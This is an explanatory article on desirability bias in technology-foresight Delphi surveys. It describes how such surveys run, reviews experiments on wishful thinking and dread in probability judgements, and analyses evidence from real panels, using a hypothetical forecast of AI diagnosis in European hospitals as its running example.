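# Desirability bias in technology foresight Delphi forecasts

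## How technology Delphis work and what desirability bias means

A Delphi study is a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. The experts, or panelists, judge short statements about future developments, called projections. Governments and firms use the method when they have to plan with little data, and new technology has been one of its main subjects since the 1960s. Panelists often rate developments they want as more probable than ones they don't. When the desire itself makes an estimate less accurate, the error is desirability bias, or wishful thinking.

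The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, ran an early and much-copied Delphi. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked six panels about the next fifty years, on subjects from population growth to weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and eighty-two people answered at least one. The questionnaires replaced committee meetings, where a persuasive speaker can sway the group and people dislike giving up an opinion they have stated in public. The automation panel's list of 25 possible developments included the "automated interpretation of medical symptoms", an early version of the example that follows.

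### One projection from start to finish

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how soon AI will make the first diagnosis in hospitals, and a research team drafts the projection "By 2035 most hospitals use AI for first diagnosis." The draft is too vague, so panelists will interpret it differently. One will think of university hospitals in rich countries, another of every hospital in the world. One will count a program that flags suspicious X-rays, another only a system that names the illness before a doctor has seen the patient. If their answers differ, nobody can tell whether they expect different things to happen or just interpreted the projection differently. Gordon and Helmer had this problem and reworded some items between rounds. The ministry's team settles on "In 2035, more than half of the hospitals in the European Union use an AI system to produce the first diagnosis for most new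 patients."

Drafting Delphi statements takes time. In *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021) explain the procedure using their own Delphi on COVID-19's effects on European football. They held 17 drafting sessions to arrive at 15 statements, then tested the survey on other researchers and experts. They included two arguments for and two against each statement so that panelists would start from common information and consider both sides.

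The ministry's team recruits 40 panelists, among them doctors, hospital managers, insurers and software developers. Each answers three questions about the projection. Expected probability is the panelist's estimate of the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that the projection will come true by the stated date. Impact, usually rated from 1 to 5, is how much would change if it did. Desirability, usually rated on the same scale, is how much the panelist would welcome it. A doctor may rate impact high and desirability low if she expects AI diagnosis to transform the hospital but doesn't want it to. Beiderbeck and colleagues also asked their panelists how confident they felt about each topic and left space for written reasons.

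In this invented study, the first-round median for expected probability is 55 percent, and the middle half of the answers runs from 35 to 75 (the interquartile range). The team sends these figures back to the panelists with a summary of their reasons. Those who gave high numbers pointed to staff shortages, while those who gave low ones pointed to legal liability and old hospital computer systems. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) describes inviting panelists whose answers fall outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider them. A radiologist who answered 85 percent is therefore asked to explain her answer or change it. She reads the comments on liability, which she had not thought much about, and lowers her answer to 70.

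After the second round, the median is 50 percent and the middle half of the answers runs from 40 to 62. Beiderbeck and colleagues use the rule of thumb that an interquartile range no wider than a quarter of the scale indicates consensus, so this range of 22 points qualifies. The final summary gives the ministry an average or median probability, a measure of spread, the average impact and desirability ratings, and the main arguments. Consensus here means only that the answers are close together, and a panel can agree on a wrong number. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that their own predictions were reliable.

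Many recent studies drop the separate rounds. In a real-time Delphi, software updates the group result as answers arrive, and panelists can return to revise their answers at any time while the survey is open. Beiderbeck and colleagues chose this format for their 110 experts because time was short. They closed the survey after eight weeks, without consensus on every statement, and analysed only the answers of panelists who had returned at least once. They showed panelists only the group mean for each question, since more statistics might bias the revisions.

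### Asking for a year

A study can also ask when a development will arrive, rather than how likely it is by a fixed date. Gordon and Helmer reported most of their results this way. For each development, they worked out the year by which each panelist gave it an even chance of having happened, then took the median and quartiles across the panel. The median for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, with the middle half of the answers between 1972 and 1988. The median for drugs that change personality went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 over three rounds, perhaps partly because the wording had changed.

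Answers in both formats are points on the same curve, $F(t)$, which gives a panelist's probability that the development has happened by year $t$. The fixed-date question asks for $F(2035)$. The year question, in Gordon and Helmer's version, asks for the year $t_{50}$ at which $F(t_{50}) = 0.5$. Suppose a panelist with no feelings either way would give the hospital projection 40 percent by 2035 and an even chance by 2038. If a wish for AI diagnosis raises the whole curve, the same person might answer 55 percent, or 2034. Desirability bias thus makes the probability of a wanted development too high or its date too early. For an unwanted development, the probability is too low or the date too late.

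How large the error looks in years depends on how fast a panelist's probability rises over time. If it rises by five points a year, a desire that adds ten points brings the date forward by two years. If it rises by only one point a year, the same desire brings the date forward by ten years. Comparing a bias in percentage points with a bias in years therefore takes care. The year format also needs a "never" option, because a panelist who doubts that the event will ever happen may have no year by which they give it an even chance. Beiderbeck and colleagues mixed the formats in one study and advise others not to. To compare the answers, they had to reduce them to three categories (never, long-term and short-term), which lost information.

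### What desirability bias is, and what it resembles

In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, the psychologists Krizan and Windschitl (2007) define desirability bias as expecting an outcome more because it is desirable, or less because it is undesirable. This is narrower than optimism in general, which can have other causes. A panelist who has seen only the well-funded hospitals that run pilot projects may overestimate the likelihood of the hospital projection without caring whether it comes true. Similarly, Krizan and Windschitl mention people who underestimate their risk of a disease simply because they know too little about what makes a person vulnerable to it.

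The planning fallacy is the habit of underestimating how long one's own tasks will take. Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, cite people who finish their tax returns later than they had predicted. A developer on the panel who misjudges the release date of her own diagnostic software may be making this mistake, which she would make even if the product did not excite her. She can also influence the release date, whereas Krizan and Windschitl restrict desirability bias to outcomes that the forecaster cannot influence, because a runner who badly wants to win will train harder and so have a better chance. Most panelists have almost no influence over what half the hospitals in Europe will do. A few, such as a large supplier or a senior official, have some, and a somewhat higher estimate may be reasonable for them.

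A panelist with desirability bias believes the number they give. Social desirability bias, despite the similar name, means answering so as to look good, as when a doctor says 60 percent because a modern doctor ought to sound keen on AI. Anonymity weakens that motive, but it does less to prevent deliberate overstatement, as when a developer privately believes 30 percent but enters 80 in the hope that the ministry will fund the field. Organisers can also tilt a study on purpose. The foresight consultant Karlheinz Steinmüller lists inviting only experts whose opinions the organiser already knows as one way to manipulate a Delphi.

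People can also judge an outcome more probable because it would be terrible, which is called the dread effect. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and Osman (2024) found a similar effect among weather forecasters in Southeast Asia, who issued warnings denoting higher likelihoods for severe impacts than for mild ones even when the stated numerical probability was the same. A panelist who dreads AI diagnosis might therefore underestimate its probability through wishful thinking or overestimate it through dread.

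A single answer of 80 percent on the hospital projection could result from almost any of these errors, or from none of them, since 80 percent may be a good estimate.

### Why a link is not yet a bias

The data from a Delphi study can directly show a desirability-probability link, an association between how desirable panelists find a development and how probable they think it is. For example, panelists who rate AI diagnosis 5 for desirability might give it a 65 percent probability on average, while those who rate it 2 give it 35 percent. Calling this link a bias adds the claims that panelists' wishes caused the difference and that the resulting estimates are wrong.

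Panelists may rate a technology as both desirable and likely for reasons other than desirability bias. Knowledge may shape both answers, since a panelist who has read good trial results has reason to want the technology and to expect hospitals to buy it. Expectation may also influence desire, as when someone who thinks AI diagnosis is inevitable comes to accept it and rates it as more desirable. Krizan and Windschitl point out in their 2009 paper that controlling for how much people know does not remove the problem, because what matters is what they know, and two radiologists with equal experience may have read different trials. The cleanest remedy is an experiment that changes how much people want an outcome without changing the evidence, which an ordinary Delphi does not do.

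An early example comes from Gordon and Helmer's report, in which the automation panel rated ten measures against unemployment for effectiveness, desirability and probability of adoption. The three sets of averages were highly correlated. Creating new types of employment scored near the top on all three, while laws to protect household and service jobs from automation came last on each. Wishful thinking could explain this pattern, but the panel may also have reasonably assumed that governments tend to adopt measures that work and that people like.

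The claim about error needs a standard of correctness. In statistics, as Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, set out, the bias of an estimator is the difference between its average value and the true value:

$$\text{bias} = E(\text{estimate}) - \text{true value}$$

They argue that a claim of harmful bias in human judgment has to meet the same test. The judgments must be off on average across a broad range of cases, not just occasionally wrong, and the bias must make them less accurate. We also can't tell which panelists are mistaken from the link between preference and expectation alone. Before the US presidential election of 1932, Krizan and Windschitl report, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73 percent of Hoover's supporters predicted a Hoover victory. Both groups tended to expect the result they wanted, but Roosevelt's supporters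 were right. In the hospital panel, the enthusiasts' estimate of 65 percent may likewise be closer to the truth than the sceptics' 35 percent.

Technology forecasts can be judged against what happens later, but this takes many projections, because a development with a 65 percent chance fails to arrive about one time in three. If panelists gave 40 welcome developments an average chance of 70 percent and only 18 came true instead of about 28, the panel was probably too hopeful. An analyst also has to check whether the panel overestimated unwelcome and neutral developments. If it did so to the same degree, it overestimates change of every kind, and desire does not explain the excess. Forecasts can also be compared with the answers the same panelists would have given, on the same evidence, if they had no preference about the outcome. This comparison does not require waiting for the outcomes,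 but panelists never state those answers, so an analyst has to estimate them and defend the assumptions behind the estimate.

### What is at stake for funders

The distinction matters because these forecasts influence spending. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists the Delphi survey among six foresight methods that can inform public funding of innovation. If a panel puts a technology's probability at 55 percent when 40 would be right, a ministry may buy equipment too early or neglect a less exciting alternative. A firm whose panel underestimates an unwelcome rival technology may fail to prepare for it. In *Desirability bias in foresight*, Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011) report a link between desirability and estimated probability in six Delphi studies. They see a danger to decisions mainly when experts share a strong wish about the same projection.

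The arithmetic of averaging explains why sharing matters. Suppose all panelists overestimate by $b$ points because they want the same thing, and that their individual errors scatter independently around that with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected squared error of the average of $n$ answers is then

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If panelists share a bias of 10 points and their estimates vary with a standard deviation of 20, a panel of 25 has an expected squared error of 116 and a panel of 100 has one of 104. Adding panelists can't reduce the error below 100, the square of the shared bias. Recruiting more enthusiasts makes the forecast look more certain but doesn't reduce the bias they share.

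Funders have wishes too. Andy Hines, who teaches foresight and advises clients, recalls that clients have many times asked for forecasts to be removed because they were too negative, and that these forecasts often came true. A forecast can also change what it predicts. Gordon and Helmer listed self-fulfilling prophecy among the objections to their method, and a hopeful estimate that attracts enough money may bring AI diagnosis into hospitals sooner. The panel would then look accurate even if its estimate came from wishful thinking.

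## How wishes and fears change probability judgements

Since 1951, psychologists have run experiments that give people a reason to want an outcome without changing the evidence. They have found large effects on probability judgements for some questions and none for others.

### Where a wish can enter

Krizan and Windschitl divide forecasting into three stages: searching for evidence, evaluating it and turning the result into an answer. They list nine ways a desire could affect these stages, five of which can make people less hopeful about something they want. Most of the nine had little direct testing when the paper was written.

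A panelist who hopes that AI will soon make the first diagnosis in hospitals is likely to ask which hospitals already do this, and less likely to ask which have tried it and given up. People tend to look for evidence that fits the hypothesis they have in mind, and that hypothesis can come from a wish. She may also have pictured such hospitals many times because she enjoys the thought. Imagining an outcome makes its possible causes easier to recall, so the outcome can seem more likely.

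A wish can also affect how our panelist weighs the evidence she finds. Krizan and Windschitl describe an experiment by Ditto and Lopez in which participants took a test for an enzyme deficiency that did not exist. Those who believed the deficiency was harmful took longer to accept that the test was complete, repeated it more often and rated it as less accurate than those who believed it was harmless. Our panelist may likewise accept an encouraging hospital trial after reading its summary, but check the methods of a discouraging one line by line.

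A forecaster may also demand less evidence for a conclusion she welcomes than for one she doesn't. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich suggested that people ask "Can I believe this?" of welcome claims and "Must I believe this?" of unwelcome ones. One good example may be enough for people to accept a welcome claim, but they can go on doubting an unwelcome one almost indefinitely. A forecaster who chooses when to stop reading can therefore reach a hopeful conclusion early without misreading anything. If she reads all the evidence and it favours neither answer, she has to guess, and may guess the one she wants.

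Wanting something can also make people too pessimistic, because they think hard about the thing they want and neglect its rivals. Krizan and Windschitl tested this with a trivia contest in which participants earned more if their teammate won. Participants were too confident in their teammate on easy topics, such as fast-food chains, and not confident enough on hard ones, such as baroque music. They had considered how little their teammate knew about baroque music, but not how little the opponent knew. A panelist who wants a technology with obvious obstacles could underestimate its chances in the same way.

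### Deciding when to stop looking

Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, built a game in which 84 participants watched televisions and telephones move along a conveyor belt on a screen. Participants had to decide whether they were in a television factory, which sometimes produced telephones, or a telephone factory, which sometimes produced televisions. They chose how long to watch, and so how much evidence to gather, before answering. They received a reward for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong one.

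The researchers also told each participant that they had "invested" in one of the two kinds of factory. Participants received a bonus if they visited that kind and took a loss if they visited the other, whatever they answered. This gave them a reason to hope for one factory but no reason to say they were in it, and the researchers used comprehension questions to make sure they understood this.

Participants judged 53.7 percent of the factories to be the kind they had invested in, more than the actual share of that kind among those they visited. They mistook 31 percent of unwelcome factories for welcome ones, but only 25 percent of welcome factories for unwelcome ones. They also watched fewer items before judging a factory welcome, and needed a less lopsided mix of products to do so. A second experiment with 92 people gave the same results.

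To find out how the wish acted, the researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model. It represents a decision as a running tally that moves up or down as evidence comes in, with some random noise. The person answers when the tally reaches either an upper boundary, at $a$, or a lower one, at 0. The starting point $z$ is a fraction of the distance between the boundaries, so 0.5 is neutral. The drift rate $v$ is the tally's average speed, and in the model that fitted best it was

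$$v = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{evidence} + \beta_2 \times \text{desirability}$$

If we ignore the boundaries, the average tally after time $T$ is $za + vT$. A biased starting point adds a fixed amount, which matters less as evidence accumulates. A bias in the drift rate adds $\beta_2$ in every unit of time, so watching for longer does not remove it.

The researchers found both biases. The starting point was 0.512, which very slightly favours the welcome answer, and 62 percent of participants had a starting point biased in that direction. $\beta_2$ was estimated at 0.096, with a 95 percent interval from 0.082 to 0.111, and was positive for 87 percent of participants. Gesiarz and colleagues conclude that people give welcome evidence more weight. Their model supports this only indirectly, since it adds the same push towards the welcome answer whatever appears on the belt. A version in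 which desirability multiplied the strength of the evidence fitted less well.

If experts behave the same way, a panelist won't necessarily lose her bias by reading about AI diagnosis for years. But players in the game chose between two answers, whereas panelists in most Delphi studies estimate a probability.

### Yes-or-no predictions and percentages

The answer format makes a large difference in the oldest line of research, which uses packs of cards. As Krizan and Windschitl recount, Marks (1951) showed children packs in which 10 to 90 percent of the cards had pictures, and asked before each draw whether they expected a picture. Drawing a picture won a point with some packs and lost one with others. When 10 percent of the cards had pictures, almost half the children expected one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. Irwin (1953) found a much smaller gap among students,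 who expected a marked card 61 percent of the time when it won points and 48 percent when it lost them.

Krizan and Windschitl pooled such experiments in 2007 and found that the odds of people predicting a chance outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it. This would raise the share who predict it from 50 to 69 percent. The effect was strongest when the outcome had a 50 percent chance, and paying people for accuracy did not clearly reduce it.

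The effect disappeared when experimenters asked for a probability or a confidence rating instead. The standardised difference (the difference between group averages divided by the spread of individual answers) was 0.01 across nine samples. For less random events, mainly contests, it was 0.20 across five samples, which is small by the usual conventions. Results varied among those five samples. In two dart-throwing experiments, people rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did, while the trivia contest showed no overall effect.

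In *The desirability bias in predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) proposed that a wish can change a prediction but not a probability judgement because people assess evidence realistically but guess hopefully when it doesn't settle the answer. They first had 15 students predict draws from 30 decks of ten cards. A computer showed the students which card would win or lose a dollar, so the experimenter didn't know and couldn't influence their answers. Students predicted a card 68.7 percent of the time when it would win a dollar and 38.0 percent when it would lose one. The gap was widest for decks split five and five, where people can only guess.

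The researchers then replaced the cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. Most people know something relevant to such questions, and the gap shrank to 57.9 versus 52.3 percent, which could be chance. When the researchers added questions that almost nobody could answer, such as which of two unfamiliar men invented the lava lamp, the gap on those questions was 48.3 versus 30.8 percent.

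In another experiment, Windschitl and colleagues changed only the answer format. Students who had to name a card showed the usual gap, 72.3 against 37.7 percent. Those who marked a likelihood on a sliding scale averaged 52.8 and 47.8 percent, a difference just short of statistical significance. Finally, 44 students gave both a "statistical assessment" and a "hunch" for each draw. The money had no detectable effect on their assessments, but it raised their hunches about cards that would win a dollar. These results fit the guessing explanation well. However, the experiments were small, and the gap on the unanswerable trivia questions was not significantly larger than on the ordinary ones.

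A forced yes-or-no choice can magnify the effect of a slight preference. Suppose a panelist thinks AI diagnosis has an even chance of arriving by 2035. She may answer yes because she would like it to arrive, and the team will then count her with people who are certain. If panelists could answer with a percentage, she could report her actual estimate of 50%.

### When wishes do and don't move the numbers

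In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) looked for desirability bias in probability estimates and mostly failed to find it. In four of their seven experiments, people looked at a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads and estimated the chance of drawing one colour at random. Their estimates were no higher when drawing that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money.

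In two further experiments, people read stories about contests, such as parents fighting for custody of a child or firms bidding for a contract. Making one side more appealing did not raise readers' estimates of its chances, but promising them a prize if it won raised those estimates slightly. In the last experiment, people estimated how likely the Dow Jones share index was to move by more than 20 points in a week. Those who would win a prize if it did gave no higher estimates than those who would win if it didn't, but the researchers also paid for accuracy, which may have discouraged wishful estimates.

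When people rate a desired outcome as more likely, desire may not be the cause. People rate a football team's chances higher if its victory will earn them money, but they also do so when an experimenter merely draws their attention to the team.

Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that a wish affects which evidence comes to mind, but not how people judge a given body of evidence. The factory game suggests that it can affect the judging too. The findings may differ because a grid shows all its evidence at once, while people in the factory game saw products one at a time and decided when they had seen enough. Forecasting a technology is more like the factory game, since nobody can lay out all the evidence relevant to hospitals in 2035.

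Numerical forecasts can also shift toward the outcome people want when the answer is uncertain. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed people the price history of a financial asset and asked them to predict a later price. Some would earn more if that price was high and others if it was low, and everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy. People who gained from high prices predicted higher prices than those who gained from low ones. The bias was smaller for charts that left less uncertainty, and a larger accuracy bonus did not reduce it.

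Some economists describe wishful thinking as a trade, in which people enjoy a hopeful belief and pay for it in accuracy. Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, develop a general model of this kind. With one common measure of the cost of distorting a belief, and an event that either happens or doesn't, it reduces to

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\, e^{\Delta u/\delta}$$

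Here $q$ is the probability a person would give without the wish, $p$ is the hopeful probability, $\Delta u$ is how much better the event is than its alternative, and $\delta$ is the penalty for distortion. If a wish raises a panelist's probability from 40 to 55 percent, it multiplies her odds by 1.83. The same multiplier raises 5 percent to 9, and 95 percent to 97. Wishes should therefore move mid-range probabilities by the most percentage points, as the card experiments suggest. The model also implies that people become less biased when the penalty for inaccuracy is larger. If a bonus for accuracy raises that penalty, Mayraz's result counts against the model.

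### Experts with something at stake

Most of these participants were students playing for small sums. In *Desirability Bias Among Professional Investment Managers*, Olsen (1997) studied practising managers in the United States and Taiwan and concluded that they showed desirability bias too. Finance academics had long described the financial markets these managers work in as among the most efficient and bias-free. Krizan and Windschitl, however, cite the study only as evidence of a link between preference and expectation, which could also arise if the same information shaped both.

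Knowledge does not seem to protect people from wishful thinking. In *Can Accurate Knowledge Reduce Wishful Thinking in Voters' Predictions of Election Outcomes?*, Babad (1995) studied about 3,000 Israeli voters. Political science students knew some results of the previous election better than education students did, but the two groups' predictions for the 1992 election followed their preferences to the same degree. One explanation, from Massey (2011), is that experience helps people tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones but also helps them justify the forecast they prefer. An experienced panelist might rank the probabilities of ten medical technologies correctly and still overestimate all ten.

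Markets don't necessarily correct desirability bias. *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert, 2009) reports two laboratory experiments in which people who bet heavily on outcomes they wanted appeared better informed than they were. Other traders drew conclusions from those bets, and trading made the group's beliefs more wishful.

### When fear raises an estimate

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) tested for the dread effect in *Estimating the probability of negative events* by showing people an objective display of an event's probability and varying how bad the event would be. People judged an event they could control more probable when it was extremely bad than when it was fairly neutral, but severity made no difference when they could not control the event.

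This suggests that people were responding to the cost of being wrong. When there is still time for precautions, an estimate that is too low may lead to disaster, while one that is too high leads only to wasted effort. Suppose every point of underestimation costs $c_u$ and every point of overestimation costs $c_o$. The cheapest estimate, on average, is then the number that the true risk has a probability of

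$$\frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}$$

of falling below. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 12 percent, and for whom underestimates are four times as costly, does best to plan for 10 percent. Her central estimate is still 7 percent, and the other 3 points are a safety margin. If she can't do anything about the event, she gains nothing from a margin. The weather forecasters studied by Liefgreen and colleagues may have left one too when they issued stronger warnings for severe weather at the same numerical probability.

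In *How Prevalent Is Wishful Thinking?*, Joachim Vosgerau (2010) proposed that wishes and fears change probability judgements through arousal. Having a stake in an outcome is exciting or frightening, and people mistake that feeling for a sign that the outcome is likely. Both hoped-for and dreaded outcomes would then seem more probable. De Molière and Harris (2016) reported that conceptual and direct replications failed to support this account, so the account is a weak basis for expecting dread to inflate a Delphi panel's probability estimates.

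Other apparent signs of dread are hard to interpret. Radiographers have overestimated how often a shadow on a scan is a malignant tumour, but such tumours are comparatively rare, and people tend to overestimate low frequencies in general. People may also react strongly to a frightening risk without judging it likely. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that frightened people neglect probability and so exaggerate the benefits of precautions. Such people might demand the same measures against a 1 percent risk as against a 10 percent one.

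Anxiety may raise or lower people's estimates of how likely a bad event is. According to research cited in *To risk or not to risk*, people who are anxious by disposition see bad events as both more severe and more likely. But Burgh and Melo cite evidence that people think wishfully to relieve anxiety about what may happen. People also brace themselves for bad news. Krizan and Windschitl describe a study in which students who were short of money were more pessimistic than others about receiving an extra university bill. Bracing grows stronger as the news approaches, so someone forecasting an event ten years away has little reason to do it. These findings don't settle whether dread would raise or lower estimates of a distant catastrophe, including one caused by AI.

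### Whether people learn more from good news

Delphi panelists revise their answers when they see new information, so it matters whether they take in good news more readily than bad. In experiments on optimistic updating, people estimate their own risk of a misfortune such as burglary, learn the average risk for people like them, and estimate again. They tend to revise more when the average is lower than their first estimate than when it is higher.

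Critics argue that the method can produce this pattern even when people reason correctly (e.g. Shah, Harris and colleagues, 2016, *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*). Suppose a careful driver puts the average risk of a car accident at 40 percent and her own at 20. When she learns that the average is only 30 percent, she sensibly cuts her own estimate to 15. An analyst who compares the 30 percent with the driver's own 20 will classify the news as bad and conclude that she changed her estimate in the wrong direction.

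Garrett and Sharot (2014) had already addressed part of this problem in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*. They asked 32 people to estimate both their own risk and the average risk for 80 misfortunes, and classified the news as good or bad by comparing it with each estimate in turn. Under both classifications, people revised their estimates of their own risk more after good news than after bad news. This held when the researchers controlled for other differences, such as people's starting estimates.

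When the researchers compared the news with people's own estimates of the average risk, the asymmetry disappeared after the same kind of controls. People overestimated the average more often than they underestimated it, so they received good news on about 45 trials and bad news on 31. This imbalance explained most of the apparent bias. A panelist judging what Europe's hospitals will do is also estimating a fact about the world, so this result is more relevant to her than the one on personal risk. It gives little reason to expect her to learn faster from good news, though an experiment with 32 people could miss a modest bias.

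*Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* (Dricu, Bührer and colleagues, 2018) describes another statistical weakness in some surveys of personal optimism. If a disease affects one person in twenty, most people in a small sample will not get it. Many of them may be right to rate their own risk as below average, yet the sample as a whole will look too optimistic.

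### What to expect in a Delphi

Wishes can easily influence technology forecasts because the evidence is incomplete, panelists decide how much of it to consult, and nobody can check their answers for years. Krizan and Windschitl argue that people restrain their hopes when they know their forecasts will be checked against what happens. They cite experiments in which people became less overoptimistic about their own performance as the time to perform approached. Panelists should therefore give more wishful answers about 2050 than about 2028, and about an untried technology than about one with ten years of sales figures.

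Asking panelists for a percentage should reduce desirability bias, but probably less than the card experiments suggest. Participants in those experiments knew the proportion of marked cards and could give it as their answer, but panelists cannot look up the chance that most hospitals will adopt AI diagnosis. A question about the year a technology will arrive also gives them no known figure to report, and it resembles the price forecasts in which Mayraz did find a bias.

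The experiments on contests are a better guide to the likely size of the effect. If panelists' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, a standardised difference of 0.20 means that people who want an outcome and people who don't differ by 4 percentage points on average. This figure is rough because it comes from five experiments with inconsistent results. But if enthusiasts and sceptics in a real panel differ by 20 or 30 points, either wishes affect experts' forecasts far more than they affected these participants, or most of the gap has another cause, such as differences in what the two groups know.

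## The link between desirability and probability in Delphi panels

The rough calculation above suggests that people who want an outcome rate its probability about 4 percentage points higher than people who don't. Some real Delphi panels show gaps several times as large between the rated probabilities of wanted and unwanted developments, while others show none. Wishful thinking may explain part of the large gaps, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

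### Wanted, unwanted and neutral projections

In the six Delphis that Ecken and colleagues analysed, panelists rated desirable projections as more probable than neutral ones, and undesirable projections as less probable. The difference shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear.

Including neutral projections makes this more informative than comparing only wanted and unwanted ones. Suppose a panel gives wanted projections an average probability of 60 percent, neutral ones 50 and unwanted ones 45. If the three groups are otherwise alike, desirability has raised the estimates for wanted projections by 10 points and undesirability has lowered those for unwanted ones by 5. A panel that overestimated every kind of change would raise all three averages, which would not by itself produce this pattern. A panel that overestimated the probability of whatever it feared would rate unwanted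 projections above neutral ones, but Ecken and colleagues found the opposite. Some of their panelists may still have overestimated what they feared, with other panelists' wishful thinking outweighing the effect.

The three groups may also differ in ways other than desirability. A hospital panel might be neutral about most nurses wearing green uniforms in 2035 and give it a 10 percent probability because no hospital is planning it. If the same panel gives AI diagnosis 55 percent, the 45-point difference reflects facts about uniforms and software as well as any preference for AI diagnosis. Using many projections from several studies evens out some of these chance differences, but it doesn't help if research teams tend to write their desirable projections about things that are already under way.

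An analyst can avoid this problem by comparing panelists who judged the same projection but wanted it to different degrees. This requires each panelist's answers, since averaging them for each projection removes the differences between panelists. To apply the method of Ecken and colleagues, Beiderbeck and colleagues arranged their football data with one row for each panelist's answer to each statement. They found this laborious and suggest that other teams calculate simple correlations instead.

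### Working from home in 2021 and 2030

In *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, Kauffeld, Tartler and colleagues (2022) published the average ratings for every scenario in their Delphi. They first collected ideas from 460 people through open questions, then refined these ideas into 35 scenarios in six workshops. In March 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, 108 people rated the scenarios. All worked at least 20 hours a week and at least partly from home. Their expertise was first-hand experience of this kind of work, and a third held leadership positions. Participants rated the scenarios only once, so they had not seen the group's ratings when they gave their own.

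For each scenario, participants rated desirability from −3 to 3. They also estimated, as percentages, how prevalent the scenario already was and how prevalent it would be in 2030. The percentage scale ran from "not at all likely" to "very likely", which makes the answers somewhat ambiguous. Someone who answered 50 percent for 2030 may have meant that half of all organisations would work this way, or that there was an even chance of this becoming normal.

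Kauffeld and colleagues found that desirability ratings correlated with ratings of current prevalence at *r* = 0.33 and with ratings of expected prevalence in 2030 at *r* = 0.43, which correspond to 11 and 18 percent shared variation. They concluded that the link between desirability and probability grows stronger over time and interpreted this as a sign of optimism about the future.

The study does not specify whether its correlations of 0.33 and 0.43 were calculated from the average ratings for each of the 35 scenarios, the average ratings given by each of the 108 people, or every individual answer. The choice affects what the figures mean. Correlations of this size across only 35 scenarios would not reach the reported level of statistical significance, which leaves the other two possibilities.

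If Kauffeld and colleagues used people's averages, the result is weak evidence of wishful thinking. The list mixes welcome and unwelcome scenarios, so a participant who loves all the good ones and hates all the bad ones has an average desirability near zero, as does one who doesn't care about any of them. With about 100 people, the rise from 0.33 to 0.43 could also be due to chance, unless the ratings for the two years were very closely correlated. If they used every individual answer, the rise is much less likely to be due to chance, but the coefficients combine differences between people with differences between scenarios.

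The published scenario averages allow a clearer comparison. Participants on average wanted 19 of the scenarios and did not want the other 16.

| | 2021 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the 19 wanted scenarios | 35% | 67% |
| Average for the 16 unwanted scenarios | 35% | 47% |
| Correlation between desirability and percentage, across the 35 scenario averages | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Participants thought that wanted and unwanted scenarios were equally common in 2021, but expected the wanted ones to be far more common by 2030. They expected a significant increase in all 19 wanted scenarios, but no significant change in eight of the 16 unwanted ones. The correlation of 0.79 is not comparable with the published 0.43, because averaging over a hundred people removes most of the individual disagreement that lowers correlations.

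Desirability was more strongly linked to ratings for 2030 than to ratings for 2021. This fits the idea that wishes influence judgments more when evidence is scarce, as the experiments with cards and trivia questions suggest. People who worked from home in 2021 could see for themselves how common video meetings or overwork were, so their wishes had less room to influence their answers than when they were forecasting 2030.

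Some of the correlation with 2030 must carry over from the present, since people who think a practice is common now will tend to expect it to be common later. A partial correlation removes that part. With $D$ for desirability, $C$ for current prevalence and $F$ for future prevalence, it is

$$r_{DF \cdot C} = \frac{r_{DF} - r_{DC}\, r_{CF}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{DC}^2)(1 - r_{CF}^2)}}$$

Kauffeld and colleagues do not report $r_{CF}$, the correlation between the two percentages. But because $r_{DC}$ is 0.33 and $r_{DF}$ is 0.43, the partial correlation must be at least 0.29, whatever $r_{CF}$ is. Desirability therefore correlated with the growth that participants expected as well as with the level they saw around them.

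The wanted and unwanted scenarios also differed in kind. Many of the unwanted ones describe side effects of remote work that participants already considered widespread, such as stress from constant availability (54 percent). Many of the wanted ones describe new tools and practices with plenty of room to grow. A fairer test uses only technologies that participants rated below 20 percent for 2021. Participants wanted three of these: lifelike meetings in virtual space, meetings with an AI assistant, and screens linking office kitchens to colleagues at home. Their average rating rose from 12 percent for 2021 to 57 percent for 2030, a gain of about 45 points. Participants did not want the other two, performance evaluation by algorithm and monitoring by webcam, whose average rose from 10 to 34 percent, a gain of about 24 points. Five scenarios are too few to settle much, but the difference in kind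 doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Panels with a weak link or none

Two other Delphis also link higher desirability with higher probability, but they add little evidence. *Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study* (Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck, 2020) describes a panel of 43 people who rated projections about door-to-door air travel in 2035. On scales from 1 to 7, a scenario of well-connected journeys averaged 6.3 for probability and 6.0 for desirability. Personalised journeys averaged 6.0 and 5.5, and a disruptive "game changer" averaged 4.5 and 4.2. The three scenarios rank in the same order on both scales, but that would happen by chance one time in six. The team had also left out the ten projections on which panelists disagreed most.

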